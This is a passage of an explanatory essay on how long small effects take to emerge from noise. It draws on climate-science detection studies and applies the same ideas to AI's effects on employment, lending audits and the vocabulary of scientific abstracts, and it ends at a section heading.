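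The figure of 2.13 effective clusters is uncertain, as Bertamini and colleagues acknowledge. Another reasonable way of weighting the countries gives 5.5 effective clusters and a floor of 0.86. In simulations matched to the data, the effective number was between 1.8 and 7.2 in 90% of runs. The floor is also calculated from the same standard error as the estimate, so an estimate that isn't significant always lies below it, and comparing the two adds little to the significance test. It is more informative to compare the floor with effects found in other studies. According to Bertamini and colleagues, even the most favourable floor, 0.70, is higher than any employment effect that researchers have documented for earlier waves of automation. If AI had affected employment as much as those did, this design would probably have missed it.

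### Errors that more data does not remove

Suppose the ten lenders that adopt the AI system also install new software that counts withdrawn applications as refusals. Their recorded approval rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, although no decision has changed. With more applications, the estimated effect becomes more precise, but it settles 0.2 points below the true effect. If the system had raised approvals by 0.2 points, the two changes would cancel out, and no number of applications would reveal the effect.

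An auditor who knows that recording differences of this kind typically come to about 0.2 points in either direction can allow for them by adding 0.2² to the sampling variance. A larger dataset reduces the sampling variance but not the added term, so the minimum detectable effect can't fall below 2.8 × 0.2, or 0.56 points.

Selection causes a similar error when the chance that a case enters the dataset depends on its outcome. Suppose lenders decide 100 million applications and approve 10% of them, and a researcher obtains about a million of the records. If approved applications have a 1.15% chance of being included and refused ones a 0.98% chance, the approval rate in the sample will be about 11.5%, which is 1.5 points too high. A random sample of 400 applications would typically be about as close to the truth, because its standard error is also 1.5 points.

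The error follows from an algebraic identity:

error of the sample average = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the share of all cases that the dataset includes, and r is the correlation between being in the dataset and the outcome. In the example, f is 1%, r is only 0.005 and σ is 0.3. The number of records does not appear in the formula. If r is the same, a million records from 100 million applications have a larger error than a million from 2 million. The error disappears only as the dataset approaches complete coverage or r approaches zero.

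Selection that affects adopters and non-adopters equally mostly cancels out when an investigator compares them. Selection matters when adoption changes who applies or which cases get recorded, and a new system can easily do both.

Bertamini and colleagues found errors in their data sources that more observations would not have removed. In a second sample, covering 26 countries from 2021 to 2025, a higher hiring index was again associated with lower employment growth. But Europe's Labour Force Survey had changed its design in 2021, and the association vanished when they left out that year. They also compared two downloads of the same hiring index. In the 208 country-years covered by both, their correlation was only 0.45, and in at least 81 of them one value was positive and the other was not. They found no public notice explaining the revision.

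A very large dataset can measure the wrong quantity precisely. Bertamini and colleagues give an example from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Between June and August 2024, the share of contests that involved a model from Anthropic's Claude family fell from 34.6% to 16.4%. The Claude models' win rate against the same opponents hardly changed once the researchers held the mix of Claude models fixed, but fourteen newly added models took up 57% of the later contests. The researchers could work this out because the site had released the records of 106,134 individual contests. With only the shares, they could not have told a decline in quality from a change in which models were competing, even with a hundred times as many contests.

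## What is time of emergence, and how is it calculated?

Time of emergence is the date at which a growing signal first exceeds a chosen multiple of natural variability and stays above it. Climate scientists use it to estimate when an expected warming of roughly known size will become visible. This is the reverse of calculating the smallest effect that a fixed amount of data would reveal.

Climate scientists faced this problem before the term "time of emergence" existed. In the 1930s, according to *Framing, Context and Methods*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment report, people noticed that temperatures were rising both locally and globally, but nobody could tell whether this was a lasting trend or a natural fluctuation. Madden and Ramanathan (1980), in *Detecting Climate Change due to Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, compared the warming that climate models predicted with the year-to-year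 variation in temperature at 60°N. They calculated that the warming should already have been detectable, but it wasn't. *Climate impact of increasing atmospheric carbon dioxide*, another early paper in *Science*, predicted that the warming would emerge from natural variability by the end of the twentieth century.

Giorgi and Bi (2009), in *The Time Of Emergence (TOE) of precipitation change Hot-spots*, applied the idea to rainfall in 14 regions. They looked for the time when the projected change becomes larger than the noise "and remains so thereafter". Without that last condition, a change that exceeded the noise only briefly would count as emergence.

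### Signal, noise, ratio, date

In *Time of emergence of climate signals*, Hawkins and Sutton (2012) calculated the time of emergence for surface air temperature across the globe, using 15 climate models that each simulated 1950 to 2099.

They first estimated the signal, S. The local temperature in one simulation contains both the warming and the model's own random weather. To separate the two, they fitted a smooth curve to each model's global average temperature, which removes most of the year-to-year fluctuation. Then they used regression to find how strongly each place follows that curve. If a place warms by 1.5°C for every degree of global warming, its signal is 1.5 times the global curve, measured from the 1986–2005 average.

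They calculated the noise, N, as the standard deviation of the yearly or seasonal averages in each model's pre-industrial control simulation, a run without human influence on the climate.

The third step is to choose a threshold for the signal-to-noise ratio, S/N. Hawkins and Sutton used 1 and 2. If the noise follows a bell curve, an average year at a ratio of 1 is warmer than 84% of years in the old climate, and at a ratio of 2 it is warmer than 98% of them. The time of emergence is the first year the ratio crosses the threshold. For example, in a place that warms by 0.03°C a year with noise of 0.5°C, the ratio reaches 1 after about 17 years and 2 after about 33.

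The threshold is a convention, so the IPCC recommends stating it along with the date of emergence. The definition of noise matters just as much. Hawkins and Sutton used the variability of single years because single years matter more to people who have to adapt. Earlier studies had used the variability of 20-year averages, which is much smaller. If the years were independent, it would be smaller by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, and a steady trend would emerge 4.5 times sooner. Giorgi and Bi counted the disagreement between models as noise. Better models could reduce that disagreement, but not the climate's year-to-year variation.

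Hawkins and Sutton found that the time of emergence differed between models by at least 30 years in the three regions they examined closely, and by as much as 60 years in some. Some of this spread comes from the signal, because the warming projected for 2040 at some high latitudes varied between models by up to 4°C. The rest comes from the noise, because the models' standard deviations for natural variability differed by up to a factor of three. Replacing each model's noise with the median of all the models did not consistently narrow the range. Ten simulations with a single model gave dates with a standard deviation of less than three years, so chance contributed little to the spread.

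For a steady trend of b a year, the signal reaches k times the noise σ after kσ/b years. The wait is proportional to the noise and inversely proportional to the trend, so an error in either one shifts the estimated date. By this formula, with a trend of 0.03°C a year and a threshold of k = 2, emergence takes 20 years if the noise is 0.3°C and 60 years if it is 0.9°C. Halving the trend changes these to 40 and 120 years, which doubles the range between them from 40 to 80 years. Hawkins and Sutton found the same pattern in the scenario with the lowest emissions, where slower warming gave later dates and a much wider spread.

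### Emergence is not detection

Detection time is the length of record that a statistical test needs to find an effect with a stated power. A trend can be statistically significant long before it is large compared with natural variability. In *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, Li, Thompson and colleagues find that winter warming near London becomes statistically significant after 41 years but takes 74 years to exceed twice the year-to-year variability.

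Both figures follow from the ratio of the noise to the yearly trend, which is about 37 years at London. Twice 37 is 74. For the time to significance, Li and colleagues give a simple approximation for yearly data without autocorrelation:

T = 3.6(σ/b)^(2/3)

With a ratio of 37, this gives 40 years, and their full equation gives 41. (The trend and noise they print for London, 0.02°C a year and 0.6°C, imply a ratio of 30, apparently because of rounding.) By then the total warming is only about 1.1 times the noise, so an ordinary cold winter in the new climate would not have been unusual in the old one. The test still finds the trend because it uses all 41 winters, and their random variations partly cancel.

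When the noise is about seven times the yearly trend, the signal exceeds 2σ and the test can confirm it, both after about 14 years. For faster trends, the signal exceeds 2σ before the test can confirm it (arithmetic).

Li and colleagues also call their date a time of emergence, but in the terms used here it is a detection time with rather low power. At 41 years the expected trend is two standard errors from zero, so about 97.5% of possible histories would show warming at London, but only about half would show a significant trend. For 90% power the record would have to be 40% longer, or about 56 years (calculated here). That is still 18 years before the warming exceeds 2σ.

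The time of emergence is useful for planning for a changed climate. Crops, buildings and habits suit the usual range of conditions, and Hawkins and Sutton argue that the major impacts are most likely once conditions move outside it. For a hidden bias in an AI system, the question is whether a quantity has changed at all, so the detection time is the relevant measure. If the system shifts approval rates by a tenth of their usual variation and then stays the same, the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 0.1 and the effect never emerges, but a long enough record can still reveal it.

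The IPCC defines detection as showing that something has changed in a defined statistical sense, without giving a reason for the change.

### The waiting time for a trend

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, wanted to know how many years a monitoring station would need to measure ozone or ultraviolet radiation before it could reveal a trend. For monthly data and a trend of ω a year, they give the number of years as

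n* = [(3.3σ/ω) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise after removing the seasonal cycle, and φ is the autocorrelation of that noise. The multiplier is 3.3 instead of the earlier 2.8 because Weatherhead and colleagues require 90% power instead of 80%. The square root is the factor by which autocorrelation widens a standard error, as described in the previous section.

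The exponent of 2/3 comes from how quickly a longer record improves the estimate of a slope. An average over n years has a standard error that falls in proportion to 1/√n. A slope gains twice from a longer record, because there are more data points and because they are spread over a longer time, so that the same random error at either end tilts the line less. Its standard error falls in proportion to 1/n^(3/2). For independent monthly data it is

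standard error of the yearly trend = σ/n^(3/2)

Setting the trend equal to 3.3 of these standard errors gives n^(3/2) = 3.3σ/ω, and raising both sides to the power 2/3 gives n. (In general the formula for a slope contains a factor of 12, but with 12 observations a year it cancels out. With yearly data it remains, and Li and colleagues' 3.6 is the cube root of 12 × 2². It is only by coincidence that the 3.3 and the 3.6 look alike.)

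Suppose the trend is 5% a decade, or 0.5% a year, and the monthly noise is 10%. Without autocorrelation, 3.3 × 10/0.5 = 66, and the wait is 66^(2/3) = 16.3 years. With φ = 0.5, the 66 is multiplied by √3 to give 114, and the formula gives 23.6 years. The actual wait is 23.4 years, because the formula slightly overstates the variance. A planner who ignored the autocorrelation would expect a result seven years too early.

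The table shows more of Weatherhead and colleagues' results, in years of monthly data for 90% power.

| Trend | Monthly noise (σ) | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a decade | 2% | 5.6 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| 5% a decade | 10% | 16.3 | 23.4 | 33.3 |
| 5% a decade | 20% | 25.9 | 37.2 | 53.3 |
| 1% a decade | 2% | 16.3 | 23.4 | 33.3 |
| 1% a decade | 10% | 47.8 | 68.7 | 98.7 |
| 1% a decade | 20% | 75.8 | 109.2 | 157.0 |

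Time of emergence depends only on the ratio of noise to trend, so a 1% trend in 2% noise takes as long to emerge as a 5% trend in 10% noise.

The wait also depends heavily on the expected trend. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a change of 5% a decade in ultraviolet radiation at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, would take 24 years to detect. Based on past changes in the ozone layer, however, they expected a trend of only 0.6% a decade there, which would take 97 years to detect.

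### Level shifts and uncertain autocorrelation

Monitoring stations rarely keep the same instrument in the same place for decades. When someone replaces or recalibrates an instrument, the readings may jump to a new level and stay there. If the analyst knows when the jump happened but not how large it was, they have to estimate the jump and the trend from the same data, and the two are hard to tell apart.

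Weatherhead and colleagues calculated how much a jump in the record lengthens the wait to detect a trend. If a fraction τ of the record comes before the jump, the wait is multiplied by about 1/[1 − 3τ(1 − τ)]^(1/3). A jump halfway through the record lengthens the wait the most, by almost 60%. In their example of a trend of 1% a year in ultraviolet radiation, with noise of 10% and φ = 0.2, the wait is 11.9 years without a jump, 15.7 years if the jump comes a quarter or three quarters of the way through, and 18.9 years if it comes halfway.

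Ignoring the jump is worse, because part of it then appears as a trend. With no autocorrelation, a 2% jump in the middle of a 20-year record looks like a trend of 1.5% a decade (own calculation). Weatherhead and colleagues found a real case in Albuquerque's 1978–1990 ultraviolet record. A model without a jump gave a decline of 0.85% a year, four standard errors from zero. When they allowed for a sudden drop in September 1986, the estimate became a rise of 0.1% a year with a standard error of 0.3%, so no significant trend was left. They didn't know what had caused the drop.

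Running the old and new instruments side by side for a while measures the jump directly, which avoids most of the loss of precision. In a ten-year record with a jump in the middle and φ = 0.5, an unknown jump multiplies the standard error of the trend by 1.8. If the overlap measures the jump to within a third of the typical monthly shock, the factor falls to 1.2. An organisation that replaces its decision software could do the same by running both versions on the same cases for a few months.

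The formula also needs a value for φ, which a planner has to estimate from the data available at the start. A few years of data are enough to estimate σ fairly well, but φ takes longer. Weatherhead and colleagues give an approximate 95% interval for the wait, which runs from n* × e^(−B) to n* × e^B, with

B = (4/(3√M)) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))

and M the number of months used to estimate φ. For an ozone record from Tateno in Japan, the formula gives a wait of 13.6 years. If the estimate of φ rested on two years of data, the interval would run from 9 to 20 years, and with five years of data from 10.8 to 17.3. This interval covers only the error in φ. An error in the expected trend comes on top, and as at Mauna Loa it can be much larger.

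### When the effect arrives all at once

Warming builds up gradually, but an organisation can adopt an AI system on one day. An effect that arrives at full size is a step, and one that grows steadily is a ramp. The waiting time for a step follows from the standard error of an average. If the level before the step is known exactly, the investigator only needs to average the months since then until the step, δ, spans 3.3 standard errors:

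months needed = (3.3σ/δ)² × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

With monthly noise of 10%, a step of 5% takes 44 months without autocorrelation and 131 months, or about 11 years, with φ = 0.5. (This formula and the figures from it are own arithmetic.)

The next table compares steps and ramps of different sizes, with σ = 10% and φ = 0.5. The last column gives when the ramp reaches 2σ. The ramp figures in the middle column are from Weatherhead and colleagues, and the other figures come from arithmetic.

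| Size of the effect | Years to detect a step of this size | Years to detect a ramp of this size per decade | Years until the ramp reaches 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 23 | 40 |
| 2.5% | 44 | 37 | 80 |
| 1% | 272 | 69 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 1,089 | 109 | 400 |

Halving the size of a step quadruples the detection time, following the inverse-square law. Halving the slope of a ramp multiplies the detection time by only 1.6 and the time of emergence by 2, because the ramp keeps growing while the investigator waits. After 69 years, a ramp of 1% a decade has reached almost 7%, while a step of 1% is still 1%. A large step can therefore be detected sooner than a ramp that adds the same amount each decade, but a small step can go undetected for far longer.

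This comparison partly favors the step, because the step formula takes the earlier level as known, whereas Weatherhead and colleagues estimate both the level and the slope from the record. An investigator who also knew the earlier level and the date the ramp began would need about 63% as much time to detect it, or 43 years instead of 69 for the 1% ramp (arithmetic). This does not change the result of the comparison for small effects.

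### Do the assumptions hold?

Weatherhead and colleagues write that environmental changes may never be exactly linear, but defend the straight line as a simple approximation familiar to scientists and policymakers. Li and colleagues found it adequate for simulated temperatures from 1970 to 2015. It would fail over a longer period, because the warming rate in the same simulations rises from roughly zero in the mid-twentieth century to about 0.5°C per decade late in the twenty-first.

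The effect of a bias in a widely used system is most likely to depart from a straight line by levelling off, because it stops growing once everyone who will adopt the system has done so. Suppose the effect grows by 1% a decade and stops growing after ten years. It then stays at 1%, and with the noise used in the table, the detection time rises from 69 years to about 280, even if the level before the growth began is known (arithmetic). The formula for a trend gives a reasonable answer only if the effect keeps growing for the whole detection time.

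The formula also assumes AR(1) autocorrelation. Phojanamongkolkij, Kato and colleagues (2014) tested it on simulated series in *A Comparison of Climate Signal Trend Detection Uncertainty Analysis Methods*. They judged it adequate when the correlations die away steadily, but recommended another method when the correlations alternate between positive and negative as they fade. In 11 years of measurements from one satellite programme, they found the first pattern in the sunlight the Earth reflects and the second in the heat it emits.

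Long-term persistence in the noise delays detection even more. Franzke found signs of it, together with nonlinear warming, in temperature records from central England, Stockholm, and two polar stations. If the noise in the step example is fractional Gaussian noise with the same correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months, the wait to detect a 5% step rises from 11 years to about 740. Halving the step then multiplies the wait by about 28 instead of 4 (own calculation). The difference between 11 and 740 years comes entirely from the assumed type of noise. The 740-year figure is not a forecast, since no record that long would have stable noise.

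The step formula treats the baseline as exactly known, but a real baseline is an average of noisy months. With a ten-year baseline and independent months, the 44-month wait for a 5% step becomes 68 months. With a three-year baseline, the test never reaches 90% power, because waiting longer doesn't reduce the error in the baseline. So to reach 90% power, the baseline has to be longer than the wait the formula gives. With φ = 0.5, that means more than 11 years of records from before the step.

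The baseline must also be free of the effect, because a contaminated baseline hides part of it. Hawkins and Sutton measured warming relative to 1986–2005, which suited their interest in adaptation, although the climate had already warmed by then. *The timing of anthropogenic emergence in simulated climate extremes* (King, Donat and colleagues, 2015) used 1860–1910, when human influence was much smaller. If a system was already in use for half of the baseline period, the apparent step is half its true size and the wait to detect it is about four times as long (arithmetic).

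King and colleagues also replaced the signal-to-noise ratio with a test that compares whole distributions. They took successive 20-year windows and tested whether each differed significantly from the baseline in its average or shape. This suits extremes, where a change in the spread can matter as much as a change in the average. When they applied the method to average temperatures in simulations without human influence, at each location most of the simulations correctly showed no emergence. At several real weather stations with long records, however, changes of instrument had produced emergence dates that were too early, because the test responds to any difference in distribution, whether or not the climate caused it.

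Li and colleagues point out another problem with choosing the first date that passes a test. Testing again every year gives many chances of a false alarm. If observations are independent and nothing has changed, ten tests at the 5% level on a steadily growing record have about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one significant result. To guard against this, King and colleagues required every later window to differ from the baseline as well. They also didn't count emergence after 2060, because their simulations ended in 2099 and could not show whether it lasted. Someone monitoring real decisions, unlike someone using a simulation, has to wait for the later windows, so they can know the date of emergence only some years after it has passed.

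## How long did known environmental signals take to emerge?

Once researchers know what causes a signal, they can simulate the world with and without that cause and calculate when the difference would first have become detectable. For environmental changes, the calculated time to detection ranges from seven years to several centuries. Even for a single cause, this time can vary by decades depending on what people measure.

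### Stratospheric cooling

Carbon dioxide warms the troposphere, roughly the lowest 15 km of the atmosphere, and cools the stratosphere, which extends from there to about 50 km. Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald predicted this in 1967 with a simple climate model, and measurements from weather balloons and satellites later confirmed it.

In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) estimated that scientists with today's instruments and climate models could have detected this influence in about 1885, after 25 years of measurements starting in 1860. With measurements from only the northern mid-latitudes, they would have needed until 1894.

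Carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with about 54 between 2000 and 2024, according to Scientific American's *A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*. The same emissions warmed the troposphere, but that warming emerged only in the second half of the twentieth century. Someone who monitored only the troposphere would therefore have waited at least 65 years longer for a signal. In parts of the Southern Ocean and the subpolar North Atlantic, human-caused warming has still not clearly emerged, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service.

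The 1885 date comes from simulations, because nobody measured the stratosphere in 1860. Its accuracy depends on whether nine climate models have the right emissions, response to those emissions and amount of natural variability. The researchers compared the models with modern observations and found no error that would overturn the result. But global satellite records go back only to the late 1970s, so they are a weak check on how the models simulate natural swings that last for decades.

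The thought experiment also assumes that nineteenth-century scientists had knowledge they lacked. They knew that carbon dioxide traps heat, but nobody predicted the pattern of warming below and cooling above until 1967. With satellites alone, they might have recorded the cooling without knowing that it mattered.

### How the fingerprint method works

The 1885 date also depends on the method. Santer's group looked for a fingerprint, the pattern a cause is expected to leave across several measurements, instead of a change in one average. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2023), in *Exceptional stratospheric contribution to human fingerprints on atmospheric temperature*, applied the method to satellite measurements of six layers of the atmosphere from 1986 to 2022. It has five steps:

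1. They averaged 32 simulations of the historical climate from nine models and extracted the main pattern of temperature change by latitude and height. This pattern is the fingerprint.
2. For each year of satellite data, they multiplied the temperature change at each latitude and height by the fingerprint's value there, then added up the products. A year scores high if its temperatures resemble the fingerprint.
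3. They fitted a straight line to the yearly scores, first over five years and then over longer and longer periods. The slope of the line is the signal.
4. They scored 4,050 years of simulations with no outside influence on the climate in the same way, and fitted lines to stretches of the same length. The standard deviation of those slopes is the noise.
5. They divided the signal by the noise. If the ratio is above 3, natural variability alone is an unlikely explanation.

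A simplified example with two layers shows why this helps. Suppose the fingerprint is +1 for the lower layer and −1 for the upper one. If greenhouse gases warm the lower layer by 0.2°C and cool the upper layer by 0.2°C, the score is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A larger natural fluctuation that warms both layers by 0.5°C scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A fluctuation with the same shape as the fingerprint would not cancel, so the method works best when natural patterns look different from the one the cause produces.

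The table shows the signal-to-noise ratios that Santer and colleagues found over the full 37 years.

| Layers included | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Two layers of the troposphere | 4.6 to 6.6 |
| The same two and the lower stratosphere | 6.7 to 9.0 |
| All six layers | 37.3 to 38.7 |
| Only the three layers of the middle and upper stratosphere | 49.3 |

Adding the middle and upper stratosphere, roughly 25 to 50 km up, raised the ratio about fivefold. The signal there is large, with 1 to 2°C of cooling since 1986, and natural variability on these timescales is low. The patterns also differ, since human influence cools this region at every latitude, while the main natural fluctuations warm the tropics and cool higher latitudes, or the reverse.

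If the noise is independent, the 2/3 power rule for trends implies that a fivefold higher signal-to-noise ratio would cut the wait to about a third. But adding measurements can lower the ratio. The upper three layers alone had a higher ratio than all six together, because the lower layers added more noise than signal.

The result has some weaknesses. The models simulate significantly more stratospheric cooling than the satellites show, probably because of errors in the emissions and other influences the modellers supplied. Only one group produces suitable satellite data for the upper layers, so the three datasets in the study are not independent. But the models would have to understate natural variability by more than a factor of ten to invalidate the detection, and Santer and colleagues found no sign of such an error.

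Measuring a poorly chosen layer of the atmosphere can hide a signal that is already well established. In July 2025, a US Department of Energy report argued that the stratosphere had warmed since 2000, contrary to the fingerprint. Santer (2026), in *New Developments in “Fingerprint” Studies with Atmospheric Temperature*, replied that the claim relates only to the lower stratosphere, 15 to 20 km up. According to *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes*, cooling there weakened largely because the ozone layer began to recover, while strong cooling continued higher up. Recovering ozone warms the lower stratosphere and carbon dioxide cools it, so measurements of that layer show only the net effect of two human influences.

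### Ozone loss before the ozone hole

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Joseph Farman and colleagues reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, calculated when ozone loss would have been detectable if today's satellites had existed in 1950.

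The analysis used 16 simulations from one model that differed only in their starting conditions. For each latitude and height, the signal is the trend since 1950, averaged across the simulations. The noise is the standard deviation of the trends that remain after subtracting that average from each simulation. Emergence is the first year in which the signal exceeds 1.96 times the noise and then stays above that threshold until 2000. The dates in the table come from a fingerprint version of this test.

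| Region | Year of emergence | Years after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical upper stratosphere | 1957 | 7 |
| Upper stratosphere, worldwide | 1959 | 9 |
| Northern mid-latitudes, all heights | 1963 | 13 |
| Middle stratosphere, worldwide | 1968 | 18 |
| Lower stratosphere, worldwide | 1976 | 26 |

Ozone loss in the upper stratosphere was largest between the mid-latitudes and the poles, but it emerged first in the tropics because natural variability was smallest there.

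Total column ozone, the amount of ozone in all the air above a place, has long been the main indicator for policy, but it would not have revealed the loss so early. Between 1950 and 1960, its natural variability was at least twice the simulated loss at every latitude. The total can also hide changes when ozone rises at one height and falls at another, much as an overall approval rate would hide a system that favoured one group of applicants at the expense of another.

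Known sources of variation also affect how long emergence takes. The sun's output follows a cycle of about 11 years, which changes the amount of ozone. Guan and colleagues estimated this effect and subtracted it. When they left it in, the earliest emergence moved from 1957 to 1963, nearly doubling the wait. Greenhouse gases also delayed emergence because they slightly increase ozone in the middle and upper stratosphere, which offsets part of the loss.

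The late-1950s date is less certain than the later ones. A separate set of simulations from nine models gave similar results for 1965–1979, but it starts in 1960, so it can't confirm what happened in the 1950s. The satellite record used to check the model's variability covered only ten years. A ratio of 1.96 gives only about 50% power. For 90% power, the record from the tropical upper stratosphere would have to run about three years longer, to around 1960. This estimate is simple arithmetic that assumes a steady trend and independent noise.

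Scientists reported ozone loss in the upper stratosphere from observations in the late 1980s, about 30 years after it could have emerged. They lacked instruments that could measure ozone by height around the world, but they also had little reason to look. The early loss came mainly from carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that US companies had used since at least 1914, but Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning was about CFCs. In 1950, when CFCs were still rare, carbon tetrachloride accounted for about 69% of the human-made addition to ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine.

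### Hurricane losses

Hurricane damage is a much worse indicator. Most wind damage comes from a few storms that happen to be intense when they reach land, so yearly losses vary enormously. Crompton, Pielke and McAneney (2011) estimated that climate change would take between 120 and 550 years to emerge in US hurricane losses, depending on the climate model, after adjusting for changes in the property exposed. The estimate for an ensemble of 18 models was 260 years.

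Later the same year, Emanuel's *Global Warming Effects on U.S. Hurricane Damage* found shorter emergence times with a different method. For each of four climate models, he simulated 5,000 storms reaching the United States, in both the late twentieth-century climate and a warmer one a century later. He then calculated the wind damage each storm would do to a fixed set of insured properties. From these storms he built 1,000 possible histories per model, in which the climate changed steadily from the earlier state to the warmer one.

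Both studies counted the signal as having emerged once fewer than 5% of the simulated histories had a downward trend. In Emanuel's study this took 40, 113 and 170 years with three of the four models. The last two figures are extrapolations, because the simulated histories were only 100 years long. With the fourth model, damage declined slightly, and the decline didn't emerge within 200 years.

Part of the difference comes from how the studies turned storms into losses. Crompton and colleagues assumed that storms reaching land would change in the same proportion as all Atlantic storms, which leaves out changes in where storms go. They also sorted storms into the five categories of the Saffir–Simpson scale. If a category 5 storm becomes stronger, it does more damage but stays in category 5, so their method would miss the increase. Emanuel simulated the tracks and wind speeds directly. The studies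 also used different sets of climate models, which probably matters a great deal, since the results from Emanuel's four models ranged from emergence in 40 years to no emergence.

Neither set of figures is a safe upper limit. Both studies left natural variations lasting several decades out of the noise, and including them would lengthen the wait. The emergence criterion is also lenient. When 5% of histories have a downward trend, an ordinary test at the 5% level would find a significant upward trend in only about 38% of all histories. For 90% power, Emanuel's three times become roughly 64, 180 and 270 years, calculated assuming a steady trend and bell-curve noise. However, Emanuel also represented all the property by 100 points on the map, which lengthens the wait by making losses more erratic than they should be.

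Emanuel also compared the distributions of total damage in the changing climate and in an unchanging one, and found that they became clearly different in as little as 25 years. His main example is the model that took 40 years to show a trend, so the relevant gap is between 25 and 40 years, not 25 and 170. The distributions can be told apart earlier because each comes from 1,000 simulated histories, whereas people living through the change see only one.

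Emanuel concluded that people setting policy on hurricane damage should use the projected shift in probabilities and not wait for a significant trend in losses. An insurer needs the best estimate of next year's expected loss, and warming changes that estimate well before anyone can detect a trend in past claims. The argument requires good evidence other than the losses themselves. Here it comes from climate models, but they disagree, and the fourth model would have led the insurer to lower its estimate slightly.

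The same reasoning applies to a biased decision system. If an audit shows that a lending system lowers approvals for some applicants, a regulator doesn't have to wait for a significant decline in the national approval rate. A regulator who has only the national rate still faces the long waiting times in full.

### Has warming accelerated?

A change in a trend's rate is harder to detect than the trend itself. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.02°C a year, with independent yearly noise of 0.1°C. Detecting the warming with 90% power takes about 15 years of data. If the rate then increases by half, to 0.03°C a year, an analyst who compares the slopes before and after the change needs about 30 years of data on each side. If the old rate were already known exactly from a long earlier record, about 23 years of data after the change would be enough (arithmetic). In practice the date of the change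 is also unknown, and testing many possible dates makes false alarms more likely.

This difficulty has caused disputes. Some people claimed that warming had levelled off over the two decades before about 2017, but *Tropospheric Warming Over The Past Two Decades* rejects this on the basis of satellite measurements. Moving the start date slightly can change a trend over one or two decades a lot, so the paper recommends using longer periods or averaging over all possible short ones. Warming did slow temporarily in the Arctic from the late 1990s to the early 2010s, but the study described in the idw release attributes this to natural variability.

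More recently, researchers have disagreed about whether warming has sped up. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, tested surface temperature records up to 2023 and found no change in the warming rate since the 1970s in most of them. They calculated that a change would be detectable only if the rate had increased by at least 55%. Foster and Rahmstorf, in the 2025 preprint *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun, and found that temperatures after 2015 rose significantly faster than in any earlier ten-year period since 1945.

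Both results can be correct. A real acceleration of less than 55% could be undetectable in the raw records but detectable once analysts remove part of the noise, just as subtracting the solar cycle made ozone loss emerge six years earlier. Foster and Rahmstorf's conclusion depends on how accurately they estimated the natural effects, because an error in those estimates could look like a change in the trend.

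The choice of indicator also affects how soon the results of emissions cuts could be detected. If countries cut emissions sharply, natural variability would obscure the effect on surface temperature, and the slow response of the oceans would delay it. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* therefore looks for the first signs in the stratosphere, where human influence could have emerged by 1885.

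## Which effects of AI have already emerged from the background?

Within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, language models had noticeably changed the vocabulary of scientific papers. Almost four years after the release, researchers still disagree about whether AI has made jobs harder to get in the American occupations most exposed to it.

### Excess words in scientific abstracts

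In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues analyzed 15.1 million English-language abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and indexed by the biomedical database PubMed. They calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained each word. They adapted the method from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

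Kobak and colleagues estimated each word's expected share of abstracts in 2024 from its shares in 2021 and 2022. If the share rose between those two years, they assumed it would keep rising by the same amount each year. Otherwise, they kept it at the 2022 value. For example, a word found in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.1% in 2022 has an expected share of 2.3% in 2024. They left out 2023 because language models could already have affected it. Since the expected share is never below the 2022 value, the method tends to understate the excess for a word that was already becoming less common.

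In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected and "underscores" almost 14 times as often. The more common word "potential" appeared in 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If people's own writing had followed the earlier trend, a language model must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts, since each abstract counts only once however often it repeats the word. The figure could be much higher, because many abstracts edited by a model don't contain "potential".

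Counting abstracts that use any of several words gives a higher bound. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer words was 13.6 points above expectation. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", the excess was 13.4 points. The published lower bound is the average of the two, 13.5% of abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year.

Vocabulary also changes for other reasons, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for every year from 2013 to 2023. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point. The Covid pandemic then pushed some words up by as much as six points, but those were subject words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown". The excess words of 2024 were almost all style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new disease or research topic would not make authors write "showcasing" more often.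 The kind of word therefore separates causes that could produce the same number of excess words, as fingerprints do in climate research.

The method can't distinguish text edited by a model from text by people who have picked up the model's writing habits. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) therefore calls the result a conditional lower bound. Under one set of assumptions, the result is a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model processed. Under another, it is only a minimum for the share whose wording departs from the earlier trend. Kobak and colleagues expect people's imitation of models to have a much smaller and slower effect.

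### Why rare words emerge so quickly

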